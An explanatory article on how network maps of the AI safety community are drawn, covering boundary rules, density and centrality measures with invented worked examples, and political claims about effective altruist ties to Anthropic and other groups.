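# Mapping the AI safety community: who is counted, and which personal ties are missed

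## What a network map of AI safety measures

AI safety is a field of research and policy work that, on the simplest account, aims to prevent or reduce the harms that AI systems cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that this account fits poorly with how many of the field's own researchers and organisations talk about it. People in the field work for AI companies, universities, nonprofits, grant-makers and governments. A network map of AI safety shows some of these people, or their organisations, as points, with a line between any two that have a chosen relation, such as a grant from one to the other or a paper they wrote together.

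The method comes from sociology, where researchers call the points nodes and the lines ties. Marin and Wellman (2009), in *Social Network Analysis*, define a social network as a set of socially relevant nodes connected by one or more relations. Hanneman and Riddle, in the online textbook *Introduction to social network methods*, write that network analysts describe actors by their relations, whereas conventional social science describes them by their attributes. For example, a survey of AI safety researchers would record each person's age, employer and opinions, while a network study would record who employs or funds whom and who writes together.

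Some well-known "maps" of the field are directories, not networks in this sense. *Map of AI safety v2* announced the 2025 edition of a popular online overview that sorts organisations, programmes and projects into 16 categories. The overview helps newcomers find a training course or an employer, but nobody could use it to calculate how closely two organisations are connected.

### What people use the maps for

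Maps of the field serve both practical and scholarly purposes. *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape* is meant to record which people and groups work on each issue, so that users can spot neglected topics and possible allies, including allies with different politics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examines whether people who study catastrophic risk from AI work with people who study its present harms, such as bias. In its co-authorship network, built from 6,442 conference papers, about 83% of ties joined authors in the same group.

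Since September 2026 a political use has drawn far more attention. Critics say that AI companies, the philanthropists who fund AI safety work and the nonprofits that warn about AI form one interlocking network. Much of their criticism is about effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence and argument to choose how to do the most good. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, calls organisations tied to the movement part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation.

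Curi and Caputo obtained a memo that was circulating in the White House (*Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, 2026). Its author, a Trump political adviser who does not work there, listed Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, among the people who "built the [effective altruism] network". The list also included his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. She is married to Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who used to lead Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. The adviser called these connections "The Anthropic knot". Both Amodeis reject the effective altruist label; Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology."

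The memo relies partly on kinship and marriage. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an investigation for the conservative student paper *The Stanford Review*, relied on other kinds of link. It targeted *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter in which some 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits had helped organise the letter, and Wang connected them to effective altruism through their funders and through their leaders' past jobs, political donations and forum accounts.

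Some of the chains are weak. In one, a leader of one of the nonprofits was a director at the grant-making group Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Longview had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried, but that fund dissolved in 2022, so the two links never existed at the same time. An undated map would show them as a continuous path.

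Critics also draw opposite conclusions from similar ties. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) presents them as a reason to doubt the independence of the groups that warn about AI. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the effective altruism movement has grown too close to the companies to restrain them. Leaders within the movement answer that it has no leader or spokesperson. In an AFP report carried by eNCA, Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said it would be "false to say EA is AI safety".

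A map can settle part of this dispute by showing whether a given set of labs, funders and nonprofits is connected, how densely, and through whom. Determining whether the people in that set act together requires evidence of what they did.

### Four populations

Most people on a map of the field come from one or more of four groups, each of which arrived at AI safety by a different route.

The critics name effective altruism more often than any other movement. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Its early causes included malaria nets and deworming. Effective altruists look for large problems that few other people work on, and they took up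 AI because global catastrophes seemed to qualify. In a 2022 guide for newcomers, the AI researcher Sam Bowman wrote that members with strong computing skills tended to drift towards AI risk.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. (Coefficient is also the main funder of Transformer, a publication about AI.) The article also says that effective altruists dominate AI safety funding but make up a small part of global health work. Robinson says that global health and development has for many years received much more of the movement's money than AI has. These claims are compatible because much of AI safety depends on effective altruists, but many of them have nothing to do with AI safety. A map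 that counts the whole movement as part of the field therefore looks very different from one that counts only its AI grant-makers.

The rationalists, the community that grew around the forum LessWrong, have an older link to AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI and one of the community's originators, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. Many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including a long Harry Potter fan fiction, with bringing them into the field. Bowman recalls that the Center for Applied Rationality, an early rationalist organisation, ran skill-building workshops that pushed participants hard to work on AI risk.

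University researchers were slower to join the field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, published the "paperclip maximizer" thought experiment in 2003, about an AI that pursues a harmless-sounding goal to disastrous lengths. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for human-compatible AI at Berkeley. The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that most academics regarded the topic as "very fringe" until quite recently. Many students are now entering the field. Most of the AI ethics researchers whom Roytburg and Miller compared with safety researchers work at universities, and anyone mapping the safety community has to decide whether to include them.

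The last population is the staff of AI companies, or "labs", chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the early 2010s, DeepMind could offer people interested in AI alignment (making AI act in accordance with human values) more resources and research time than a university could. The gap has since widened, because by 2025 training a leading model took more than 100,000 specialised chips. Many effective altruists took jobs at the labs too. Nolan and Forlini attribute this to the belief that AI could greatly advance humanity and could also destroy it.

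Many people fit several of these descriptions. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and had become head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation by the time Transformer described the field. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from the labs, and it has hired people who used to work for effective altruist funding and recruiting organisations. *AI safety ecosystem research notes* reports that the same people kept turning up in senior positions at different organisations, and that they were often funders who had taken leadership or advisory roles in groups they funded. A headcount that added up every organisation's staff list would count such people three or four times.

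Scholars disagree about how to interpret the overlap. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that the overlapping communities have merged into a single "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, sustained by web forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions. *What holds AI safety together?*, a paper by social science PhD students, uses co-authorship networks from 200 papers to describe a looser "trading zone" where universities, companies and nonprofits exchange knowledge and money but stay autonomous. They may both be right, since the first paper studied practices and the second studied co-authorship.

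Membership comes in degrees, and one person can have ties to several groups, so the safest way to draw a map is to record particular ties, such as where someone worked or which fund gave them a grant, rather than sort everyone into exclusive groups. Marin and Wellman recommend this approach for groups in general. It also avoids applying a label to people who, like the Amodeis, say it is not theirs.

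### From shared memberships to ties

Few sources list relations between people directly. They usually list people with something they share, such as an employer, a board or a paper. These data form a two-mode network, which has two kinds of node (people and the things they share), and a map-maker derives ties between people by linking everyone who shares an item. The critics' word "interlocking" has an older and fairly exact meaning in sociology. Sociologists have long studied industries in this way through "interlocking directorates", where one person links two companies by sitting on both boards.

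Converting papers into ties between co-authors gives large groups too much weight. A paper with two authors produces one tie, while a paper with ten produces 45, one for each pair of authors. *What holds AI safety together?* corrects for this by giving each tie a weight of 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of authors, so a tie from a two-author paper weighs 1 and a tie from a ten-author paper weighs a third. Without a correction like this, one paper with a hundred authors would dominate the map.

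### A nine-person example

The standard measures are easiest to follow on a small invented network. Organisation A employs four people, A1 to A4, and organisation B employs four more, B1 to B4. Within each organisation, everyone has a tie to everyone else. A funder, F, has ties to A1 and B1, and there are no other ties.

Each organisation contains six pairs of colleagues, which makes twelve ties, and the funder adds two, for a total of 14. Nine people could form 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs. Density is the share of all possible pairs that have a tie, here 14/36, or 0.39. (The example ignores direction. Money runs one way in a grant, and some studies keep track of that.)

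Density describes the whole network. The remaining scores belong to single nodes, and researchers group them under the name of centrality.

| Node | Degree | Betweenness | Eigenvector centrality (highest = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F (funder) | 2 | 16 | 0.63 |
| A1 and B1 (the funder's contacts) | 4 | 15 each | 1.00 |
| The other six people | 3 | 0 | 0.85 |

Degree is the number of ties a node has. A1 is tied to three colleagues and the funder, so its degree is 4. A2, A3 and A4 each have a degree of 3, and the funder has the lowest, 2. The textbook chapter *Centrality* treats degree as a measure of activity and describes a node with many ties as active, popular or well connected.

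A node's betweenness is the number of shortest paths between other nodes that run through it. Two colleagues reach each other directly, so their shortest path doesn't pass through the funder, F. A person in A can reach a person in B only through F, and there are 4 × 4 = 16 such pairs. The funder's betweenness is therefore 16, out of a possible 28 (the number of pairs among the other eight people).

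The count for A1 works the same way. A2, A3 and A4 each need A1 to reach the five people outside their organisation (the funder and the four staff of B), so A1 scores three times five, or 15. B1 scores 15 by the same reasoning. The other six people score zero because nobody has to go through them to reach anyone else.

When a pair has two shortest paths, each path counts as half. If a second funder also had ties to A1 and B1, each of the 16 pairs would have two shortest paths, and each funder would score 8.

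So the person with the fewest ties has the highest betweenness. Betweenness captures what the chapter calls brokerage. It is the measure most relevant to the political charge, because a funder or adviser who links groups that otherwise have no contact will score high on it even with very few ties. Hanneman and Riddle note that measuring betweenness properly requires the ties among all the nodes, while a sample of people and their immediate contacts is enough for a reasonable estimate of density.

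A node has high eigenvector centrality when it has ties to other high-scoring nodes. To calculate it, everyone starts with a score of 1, and in each round a person's new score is the sum of their contacts' previous scores. After one round the funder has 2, A1 and B1 have 4, and the rest have 3. After two rounds these scores are 8, 11 and 10. The scores keep growing, but their proportions stabilize, and scaling the top score to 1 gives the values in the table. These values form the leading eigenvector of the matrix of ties, which gives the measure its name.

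The funder is last again on this measure, which *Centrality* associates with prestige. Its two contacts are the best-placed people in the network, but it has only two, while every employee belongs to a tight group whose members raise one another's scores. Whether a funder is "central" or marginal to AI safety therefore depends on the measure used. None of the scores is equivalent to power, and Hanneman and Riddle observe that sociologists agree much less on what power means than on its importance.

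The largest component is the biggest set of nodes that can all reach one another through any number of ties. In the example it contains all nine people, but without the funder there would be two components of four. *What holds AI safety together?* reports that more than 95% of the authors in its network belong to one component, and interprets this as a sign of a densely connected community. The example suggests some caution about that interpretation, because people can all belong to one component even when most of them have no contact with most others. In the example, two ties were enough to join two otherwise separate organisations.

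### Which nodes, and which ties

Every figure in the example depends on two decisions made before any counting. The first is whom to include in the study. Marin and Wellman use researchers who study a heart disease to show that an analyst can know exactly which field to map and still find it tricky to say who belongs to it. AI safety is a harder case because it has four overlapping populations. A map-maker needs to state and defend the rule for who is included, which is known as the boundary.

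The second decision is which relations to record. Marin and Wellman relay a division of relations into four broad types, all of which occur in AI safety. Similarities include shared membership of a board, social relations include kinship, marriage and friendship, interactions include advising someone or inviting them home, and flows include grants. Hanneman and Riddle point out that even a study that covers every person inside its boundary records only some of the kinds of tie those people have. Researchers often choose relations for which records are available, and these records can be lopsided. Transformer reports that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began restricting what their staff could publish around 2022, so a map of joint papers will tend to miss work done inside those companies. Grant databases and author lists do not show who is married to whom, and adding a single missing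 marriage between the staff of A and B would change the funder's score.

Either decision can make organisations A and B look unconnected. If the map-maker leaves the funder out of the nine-person network, A and B appear as separate clusters. They also appear separate if the map-maker includes the funder but records only shared employers, which leaves the funder with no ties. A reader who sees two unconnected organisations on a map cannot tell whether nothing links them, whether the map-maker left out the person who does, or whether that person is on the map but the grants are missing.

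## Deciding who counts as AI safety

Sociologists call the choice of whom to include on a map the boundary specification problem. *The Boundary Specification Problem in Network Analysis* (Laumann, Marsden and Prensky, 1983) separates the question of who has the authority to draw the boundary from the question of what kind of fact about a person puts them inside it. Map-makers tend to treat the two as one.

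Analysts can take a nominalist or a realist approach to deciding who counts. A nominalist analyst sets the rule for membership to suit a research question. Someone studying who pays for AI safety research might include everyone who has received a grant of over $50,000 for it, even if the recipients have never heard of one another. A realist analyst lets the members decide, and tries to find out whom they regard as part of the community.

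Both approaches have trouble with AI safety. Critics drew the boundary of the "Doomer Industrial Complex" from outside, which makes it nominalist, but they talk about the people inside as if they were a self-aware group. Borgatti and Halgin (2011), in *On Network Theory*, trace some of the confusion in academic network research to the same mismatch, with realists and nominalists meaning different things by "network".

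The realist approach fails when members disagree about who belongs. Anthropic presents itself as a company built around safety, but in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler says that it is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Members can also misjudge their own group. In a 2024 survey, about 250 effective altruists predicted that their community would give work on AI and other existential risks an average rating of 4.43 out of 5 for promise. The actual average was 3.84, and global health ranked among the most promising causes. An analyst who had relied on their description of the movement would have overestimated its interest in AI.

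Marin and Wellman describe three kinds of rule for deciding who counts, taken from the 1983 chapter. A position-based rule includes everyone who belongs to an organisation or holds a certain post. An event-based rule includes everyone who took part in something, such as a conference. A relation-based rule starts with a few people who clearly belong and adds those who have ties to them.

### Five people and six rules

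These options become usable once a map-maker turns them into tests that a public record can answer. Five invented people will help to compare the tests:

- A university robustness researcher studies how to stop AI models from failing on inputs that someone has tampered with. She has a grant from Coefficient Giving, publishes papers on "robustness" and says she works in machine learning.
- A lab policy employee handles a large AI company's dealings with legislators, mostly over data-centre permits. He once attended an AI safety training programme, and he tells people that he works in AI safety.
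- A rationalist blogger has written about AI catastrophe on LessWrong for ten years without pay. She calls this AI safety work, and has signed a public declaration on AI.
- A government evaluator tests new models for dangerous abilities at the UK's AI Security Institute. He had an Open Philanthropy grant as a student, attended the same programme as the policy employee, and writes papers on "AI safety" evaluations. He describes his job as security testing.
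- An AI ethics scholar studies biased hiring software at a think tank. She has published a critique with "AI safety" in its title, and signed the same declaration as the blogger.

Nobody can call an inclusion wrong without a standard. Suppose the map is meant to show people who regularly work, paid or unpaid, to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Then the blogger and the evaluator belong on it, and the policy employee and the ethics scholar do not. The robustness researcher is a borderline case, since her methods may reduce such risks but she did not develop them for that reason. (A map of everyone who works against any kind of AI harm would include the ethics scholar without question.)

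| Rule | Robustness researcher | Lab policy employee | Rationalist blogger | Government evaluator | AI ethics scholar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job at a listed organisation | yes if listed; here no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Grant from Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Paper matching "AI safety" or "robustness" | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Signature on the declaration | no | no | yes | no | yes |
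| Attendance at the programme | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Self-description as AI safety | no | yes | yes | no | no |

Each rule selects a different set of people. The blogger and the evaluator both belong, but they pass none of the same rules, so a map drawn with a single rule couldn't show a tie between them even if they talked every week. Counting how many rules each person passes doesn't solve the problem either. All five people pass at least two, and requiring three would keep the policy employee and the ethics scholar but drop the blogger.

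**Jobs.** A rule based on jobs needs a list of organisations, and the most obvious candidate is the AISafety.com map. According to *Map of AI safety v2*, users can ask the map's makers to add, remove or change entries, so the community has some say in who belongs. But the map's categories include podcasts, newsletters and "capabilities research" (work on making AI more powerful), as well as a "graveyard" of discontinued projects. Counting every entry as a current AI safety organisation would include groups that no longer exist and some whose main work is not safety.

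The map-maker then has to decide whether to count an organisation's whole staff. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the September 2025 count that supplied the list for the table above, counts 40 full-time technical safety workers at Anthropic. Nolan puts the company's total headcount in November 2026 at more than 5,000. Growth in the safety teams between those dates could not plausibly close the gap. Counting the whole staff includes people like the policy employee, but also thousands of engineers and salespeople, while counting only the safety teams requires deciding which teams those are. Both methods miss people who work alone and academics whose departments are not on the list.

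**Grants.** This rule counts people by their connection to a funder. Grants are easier to verify because large funders publish them. The rule misses most people on a company or government salary, and therefore much of the best-paid work in the field. It can also count the wrong recipient. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit, helps Coefficient Giving administer grants and handles expenses for 26 research groups, so a database may list it instead of the researchers. Some recipients do much other work too. Non-Trivial, which gives young researchers mentors and scholarships, also covers climate, biosecurity and global health, and by one estimate spends 10 to 25% of its effort on AI risk. A grant may also reflect a past connection. The evaluator received his as a student, and the funder has no leverage over him now.

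Searching papers by keyword finds people whom no funder or employer list would include, but the results depend heavily on the search terms. A search that leaves out "robustness" may miss a researcher who works on it. Searching for "AI safety" also brings in people who write about the field to criticise it. The method misses most policy staff, as well as bloggers who publish on forums rather than in journals or at conferences.

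A map of the community built from signatures depends on which public statement it uses. Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Pause AI, which all campaign on AI risk, but also the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Mapping them would show a broad political coalition. A map built from the July 2026 letter asking the government to slow automated AI development would instead show employees of leading AI companies, who signed it. Neither map would include many government evaluators, because civil servants are often not allowed to sign political statements.

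Programme attendance lists work better for finding newcomers. MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, reports that 80% of participants from before 2025 went on to work in the field. Using its attendance list to decide who counts would therefore wrongly include about one in five of these participants. It would also leave out nearly everyone already established when the programme began in 2021, including Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

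**Self-description.** This is the most realist of the six, and it respects people's own accounts of their work. But how people describe themselves depends on the audience. The policy employee benefits from the label with legislators who worry about AI, and might drop it with those who think such worries are overblown. A variant is to ask an insider who counts. For a study of hiring needs in late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at organisations it chose according to its own understanding of the field. That is a sensible way to find employers who might hire its graduates, but a map built on it would reproduce one organisation's view of who matters.

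### Growing the list from a few names

All six rules can produce a fixed list in one pass. Doreian and Woodard (1994), in *Defining and Locating Cores and Boundaries of Social Networks*, proposed an expanding selection, or snowball, instead. The map-maker starts with some people or organisations that certainly belong, looks up everyone who has a tie to them, adds them to the list and repeats the search. It helps to set an entry condition, such as ties to at least two people already on the list, and to stop when a new round adds almost nobody.

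Snowball sampling suits a field with no official membership. Starting from the evaluator and following joint papers might lead to the robustness researcher, whose employer is on no list. But the starting names strongly influence the result. A sample that began with Coefficient Giving's grant recipients could run for several rounds without reaching the ethics scholar, and it would never reach an organisation that has no ties to the rest.

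Doreian and Woodard's second procedure finds boundaries inside an existing network. It uses the k-core, the largest set of nodes in which each node has ties to at least *k* others in the set. The analyst also chooses *w*, the minimum strength for a tie to count, such as a grant of $1 million. Raising *k* or *w* removes loosely attached nodes and leaves a series of smaller cores, each inside the previous one. Doreian and Woodard demonstrated this on networks of social service agencies.

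The 2-core of the nine-person example contains everyone, since even the funder has two ties. At *k* = 3 the funder drops out, and the eight employees remain because each has three colleagues. At *k* = 4 nobody is left, because even A1 and B1, who start with four ties each, lose one when the funder goes. Defining "core" AI safety as the 3-core would therefore remove the only node that connects the two organisations. A k-core identifies tight groups but is bad at finding the people who link them, so it is a poor boundary for a map meant to find brokers.

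Policy fields are especially hard to bound. In *Studying Networks in Complex Problem Domains*, Nowell, Velez and colleagues (2018) drew on three network studies to argue that the messier the problem, the harder it is to decide where its network ends. They also argued that different ways of setting the boundary bring out different features: formal structures, isolated members, disconnected subgroups, or how long ties last.

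Their list works well for checking a map of AI safety. A list of organisations records formal structure and keeps a nonprofit on the map even if it has no ties. A snowball sample, which follows ties outward from a starting group, misses that nonprofit and any subgroup that the starting names don't reach, such as Chinese institutes on a map that starts in Berkeley. A rule based on one open letter captures a coalition that may last only a few weeks. A map-maker who wants to know whether AI safety is one community or several should therefore avoid a pure snowball sample, because one that starts from a single group can only produce a connected network.

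### Is Anthropic an effective altruist organisation?

It is also hard to decide who counts as an effective altruist, and Anthropic is the most disputed case. Torres (2026) calls it "basically an EA organization" in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*. The company's leaders disagree, and the answer depends on which kind of evidence is used.

Judged by their own descriptions of themselves, Daniela and Dario Amodei would not count as effective altruists. In addition to Daniela's remark to *Wired*, Dario said in a 2023 podcast interview that he did not consider himself an effective altruist, although he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". Shultz (2026) quotes both statements in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* and considers them evasive.

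Past pledges and statements suggest otherwise. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and Amanda Askell, an early Anthropic employee, was the 67th. In 2010 Dario Amodei wrote a guest post for GiveWell, which recommends charities based on their likely impact, about whether to give $10,000 to a group fighting tuberculosis or to one vaccinating children. Shultz also cites the 2017 wedding website of Daniela Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, which described them as "both excited about effective altruism". The co-founders' later pledge to give away 80% of their equity is weaker evidence, because many rich people with no ties to the movement promise to give away their money.

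How strongly a job at Anthropic suggests ties to the AI safety community depends on when the person worked there. Nolan reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 and that most of its early staff came from the AI safety community, many of them also from effective altruism. But the company has grown enormously since, and a description of its early staff may not fit its present staff. Askell has said that some of her colleagues are effective altruists but that it is "not a theme of the organization". Another employee, who does identify with the movement, wrote that Anthropic is much closer to it than almost any other large company but much further from it than an actual effective altruist organisation.

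Money and governance create ties between people, however they describe themselves. Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, who have been three of the movement's largest funders, were early investors in Anthropic. In 2025 the members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some formal power over the company, included Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

The leaders have reasons to avoid the effective altruist label, so their denials are weak evidence about their beliefs. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic told investors it might face extra scrutiny and regulation because of its views on safety. Being known as an effective altruist company would hardly help while the White House is attacking the movement. However, people do leave movements, and a pledge from fifteen years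 ago cannot show what someone thinks today.

Some critics go further and discount denials altogether. Shultz divides the employees who became rich from the share sale into open effective altruists, those "hiding in plain sight" and those who are merely curious. A scheme like that is useless for a network study, because an employee who rejects the label may be hiding, so no answer could place anyone outside the movement.

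The evidence supports the claim that effective altruists helped found, fund and staff Anthropic, and that its leaders do not now describe themselves as part of the movement. It does not establish what share of the current staff are effective altruists. If a map shows the pledges, investments and trust seats with their dates, readers can decide whether an old pledge makes someone an effective altruist.

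### How many people work in the field

Estimates of the field's size depend on all these choices. The 2025 analysis estimated about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two people working half-time make one), with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same analyst estimated 400 for 2022. The analyst used an AI research tool to find organisations and then visited their websites. The staff numbers came from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and the final figure for each organisation was an "intuitive guess".

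*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* draws the field's boundary tightly in some places and loosely in others. Its non-technical list has 489 full-time equivalents at 45 organisations. The European AI Office and the British and American government institutes account for 85 of them. Another 55 are at the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which all work broadly on AI and society. Removing these six bodies would cut the total by more than a quarter. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre said that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff did work relevant to the risks of transformative AI.

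Other readers thought the total was too low. One academic objected that the analysis measured "the number of people working at AI safety organizations", and so missed researchers who do safety work without calling it that. The analyst agreed. Another reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, compared with 30 in the table. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley counted about 18 technical staff there, compared with the table's 10.

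One commenter noticed that the 2025 analysis raised the estimates for earlier years. In 2022 the analyst had estimated that there were under 50 technical researchers in 2016, but the new estimate for 2016 was over 100. The commenter reasoned that if each count misses people who turn up later, the true current number might be 50 to 100% higher than the estimate, or 900 to 1,200 technical workers instead of 600. The analyst explained part of the change differently. In the new model, every organisation had always been its current size, so DeepMind was listed with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. This makes the historical curve a poor guide to growth, but it does not affect the 2025 total, which the evidence can only narrow to about one to two thousand, depending on the definition.

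The political argument depends on what share of these people identify as effective altruists, and the available surveys are badly suited to measuring that. The 2024 survey of effective altruists had a companion survey of about 125 alignment researchers. The organisers recruited for both through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, so any share of effective altruists among the researchers would partly reflect who reads those sites. They also aimed the effective altruist survey at people who were not doing technical alignment work, whereas a study of overlap would need to survey the two groups together. In 2023 the organisers of an effective altruism meeting chose 54 AI safety experts and asked them how the field and the movement should relate to each other, but only 19 replied.

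Surveys from outside the movement use other boundaries. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) covered 111 AI experts and sorted them by professional role into safety researchers, academics and industry professionals. Participants needed graduate coursework in machine learning or a year of professional experience with it. That requirement makes sense for a survey of technical opinion, but it would exclude many policy staff and probably the blogger. The categories also overlap, since a professor can be a safety researcher. A sound estimate of the effective altruist share would require sampling names at random from a staff list, such as the 2025 one, and asking each person whether they identify, or ever identified, as an effective altruist. Without that, a map-maker should not give a percentage.

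### Choosing a rule for the question

Laumann and colleagues argued that the validity of network data depends on how well the network's boundary fits the social system under study. For AI safety, this means that anyone mapping the community has to decide what question the map should answer before listing who belongs on it.

Papers are the natural basis for finding out who collaborates on research, with keywords that include neighbouring topics such as robustness. Programme lists and job histories are better for finding out where new staff come from. A study of how the community sees itself needs the realist approach, in which researchers ask a varied set of members to name others and keep those whom several people name independently. That map would probably include the blogger but might leave out the policy employee.

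Questions about political influence need a boundary wider than the AI safety field. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a debate among many competing voices, not two sides, and the guide's illustration places David Sacks and the right-wing commentator Steve Bannon beside the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. None of the six rules would reliably select Sacks, who has more influence over American AI policy than most people on any AI safety map. For a study of one bill, a good boundary is everyone who testified, lobbied or signed a letter about it, on any side.

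Mapmakers should not choose whom to include by the tie they are trying to find. Suppose a critic wants to know whether the groups calling for AI regulation depend on a single funder, and builds the list from that funder's grants database. Every group on the map will have a tie to the funder, and the funder will be at the centre, because the list includes only its grantees. If the critic instead starts from the groups that lobbied for an AI regulation bill and then looks up their grants, the funder may still be at the centre, but the method will not have guaranteed that result.

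## How the boundary changes density and centrality

A funder's own grants database distorts a map more obviously than most other boundaries do. Analysts can calculate some of the subtler effects in advance, and researchers have measured others by deleting people from complete networks.

### Density falls as a network grows

A group of *n* people has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a map with *m* ties has a density of 2m/(n(n − 1)). Each tie adds one to the degree of two people, so the average degree is 2m/n. Density is therefore the average degree divided by n − 1.

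Density therefore falls as a network grows, unless people add contacts in proportion. The headcount described earlier put the field at 400 people in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. If everyone in AI safety had ten ties in both years, density would have fallen from 0.025 to 0.009. An analyst comparing the two figures might conclude that the community was fragmenting, although people in it would have as many contacts as before.

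For the same reason, the density of a small group is not a useful benchmark for a whole field. The nine-person example had a density of 0.39. To match that, people in a field of 1,100 would each need ties to about 430 others on average.

### One population, four maps

An invented population of 100 people shows how much density and centrality depend on who is counted. It has 20 effective altruists and rationalists ("movement members"), 30 lab staff and 50 academics. To keep the arithmetic simple, each person belongs to only one group. The table gives the number of ties within and between the groups and, in brackets, the share of possible pairs that have a tie.

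| | Movement members | Lab staff | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement members | 76 (0.40) | 60 (0.10) | 20 (0.02) |
| Lab staff | | 87 (0.20) | 45 (0.03) |
| Academics | | | 49 (0.04) |

There are 337 ties in all. Four map-makers who agree about every one of them, but draw the boundary in different places, get these results:

| Who is on the map | People | Possible pairs | Ties | Density | Average degree |
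|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement members | 20 | 190 | 76 | 0.40 | 7.6 |
| Movement members and lab staff | 50 | 1,225 | 223 | 0.18 | 8.9 |
| Lab staff and academics | 80 | 3,160 | 181 | 0.057 | 4.5 |
| Everyone | 100 | 4,950 | 337 | 0.068 | 6.7 |

The map of movement members and lab staff is about three times as dense as the map of lab staff and academics. By choosing which map to publish, a critic could make the community look like a tight clique, or a defender could make it look like an ordinary research field, without misreporting any ties.

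Density and average degree can also move in opposite directions. Adding lab staff to the map of movement members lowers density from 0.40 to 0.18 but raises the average number of contacts per person from 7.6 to 8.9. A map-maker who reports only one of these measures can make the same change look like a looser or a tighter network.

The density of the full map, 0.068, is an average of the six shares in the first table, weighted by the number of pairs each share covers. Of the 4,950 pairs, 3,725 include at least one academic, so the density mostly reflects how few contacts academics have. Pairs of movement members, the group that interests the critics most, make up less than 4%. Reporting the six shares separately is more informative, because adding or removing one group leaves the shares for the others unchanged.

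### Two researchers who change places

The boundary can also reverse a ranking. Among the 30 lab staff, R has ties to four lab colleagues, one movement member and nine academics. S has ties to six lab colleagues, six movement members and no academics.

| Who is on the map | R's degree | S's degree |
|---|---|---|
| Movement members and lab staff | 5 | 12 |
| Lab staff and academics | 13 | 6 |
| Everyone | 14 | 12 |

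S has two more ties than R among lab staff and five more among movement members, but R has nine more among academics. R therefore leads on any map that includes the academics, and S leads on the rest.

Analysts often divide degree by n − 1, the number of contacts a person could have, to compare maps of different sizes, but the resulting score still depends on the boundary. S has the same 12 ties on the map of 50 people and the map of 100, but S's score falls from 0.24 to 0.12.

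Betweenness, unlike degree, depends on more than a person's own contacts, so an omission can change the score of someone who had no tie to the omitted person. In the nine-person example, the funder had the highest betweenness, 16. Suppose the map-maker leaves out B2, B3 and B4, none of whom has a tie to the funder. The funder keeps both its ties, but it now links the four people in A with only one in B, so its betweenness drops to 4. A1, the funder's contact in organisation A, now has the highest betweenness, 6.

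A map-maker could easily make this mistake by including only B's senior staff. Leaving out B's junior employees would make the funder look less important as a broker.

### Random and selective omissions

Leaving people out at random has little effect on density. Suppose a map-maker picks 50 of the 100 people at random. A tie remains only if both people are picked, and the chance of that is 50/100 × 49/99, or just under a quarter. On average, about 83 of the 337 ties remain. The number of possible pairs falls in the same proportion, from 4,950 to 1,225, so the expected density is still 0.068, though any single sample will come out somewhat higher or lower. Average degree roughly halves, from 6.7 to 3.3, because each person on the map loses about half of their contacts.

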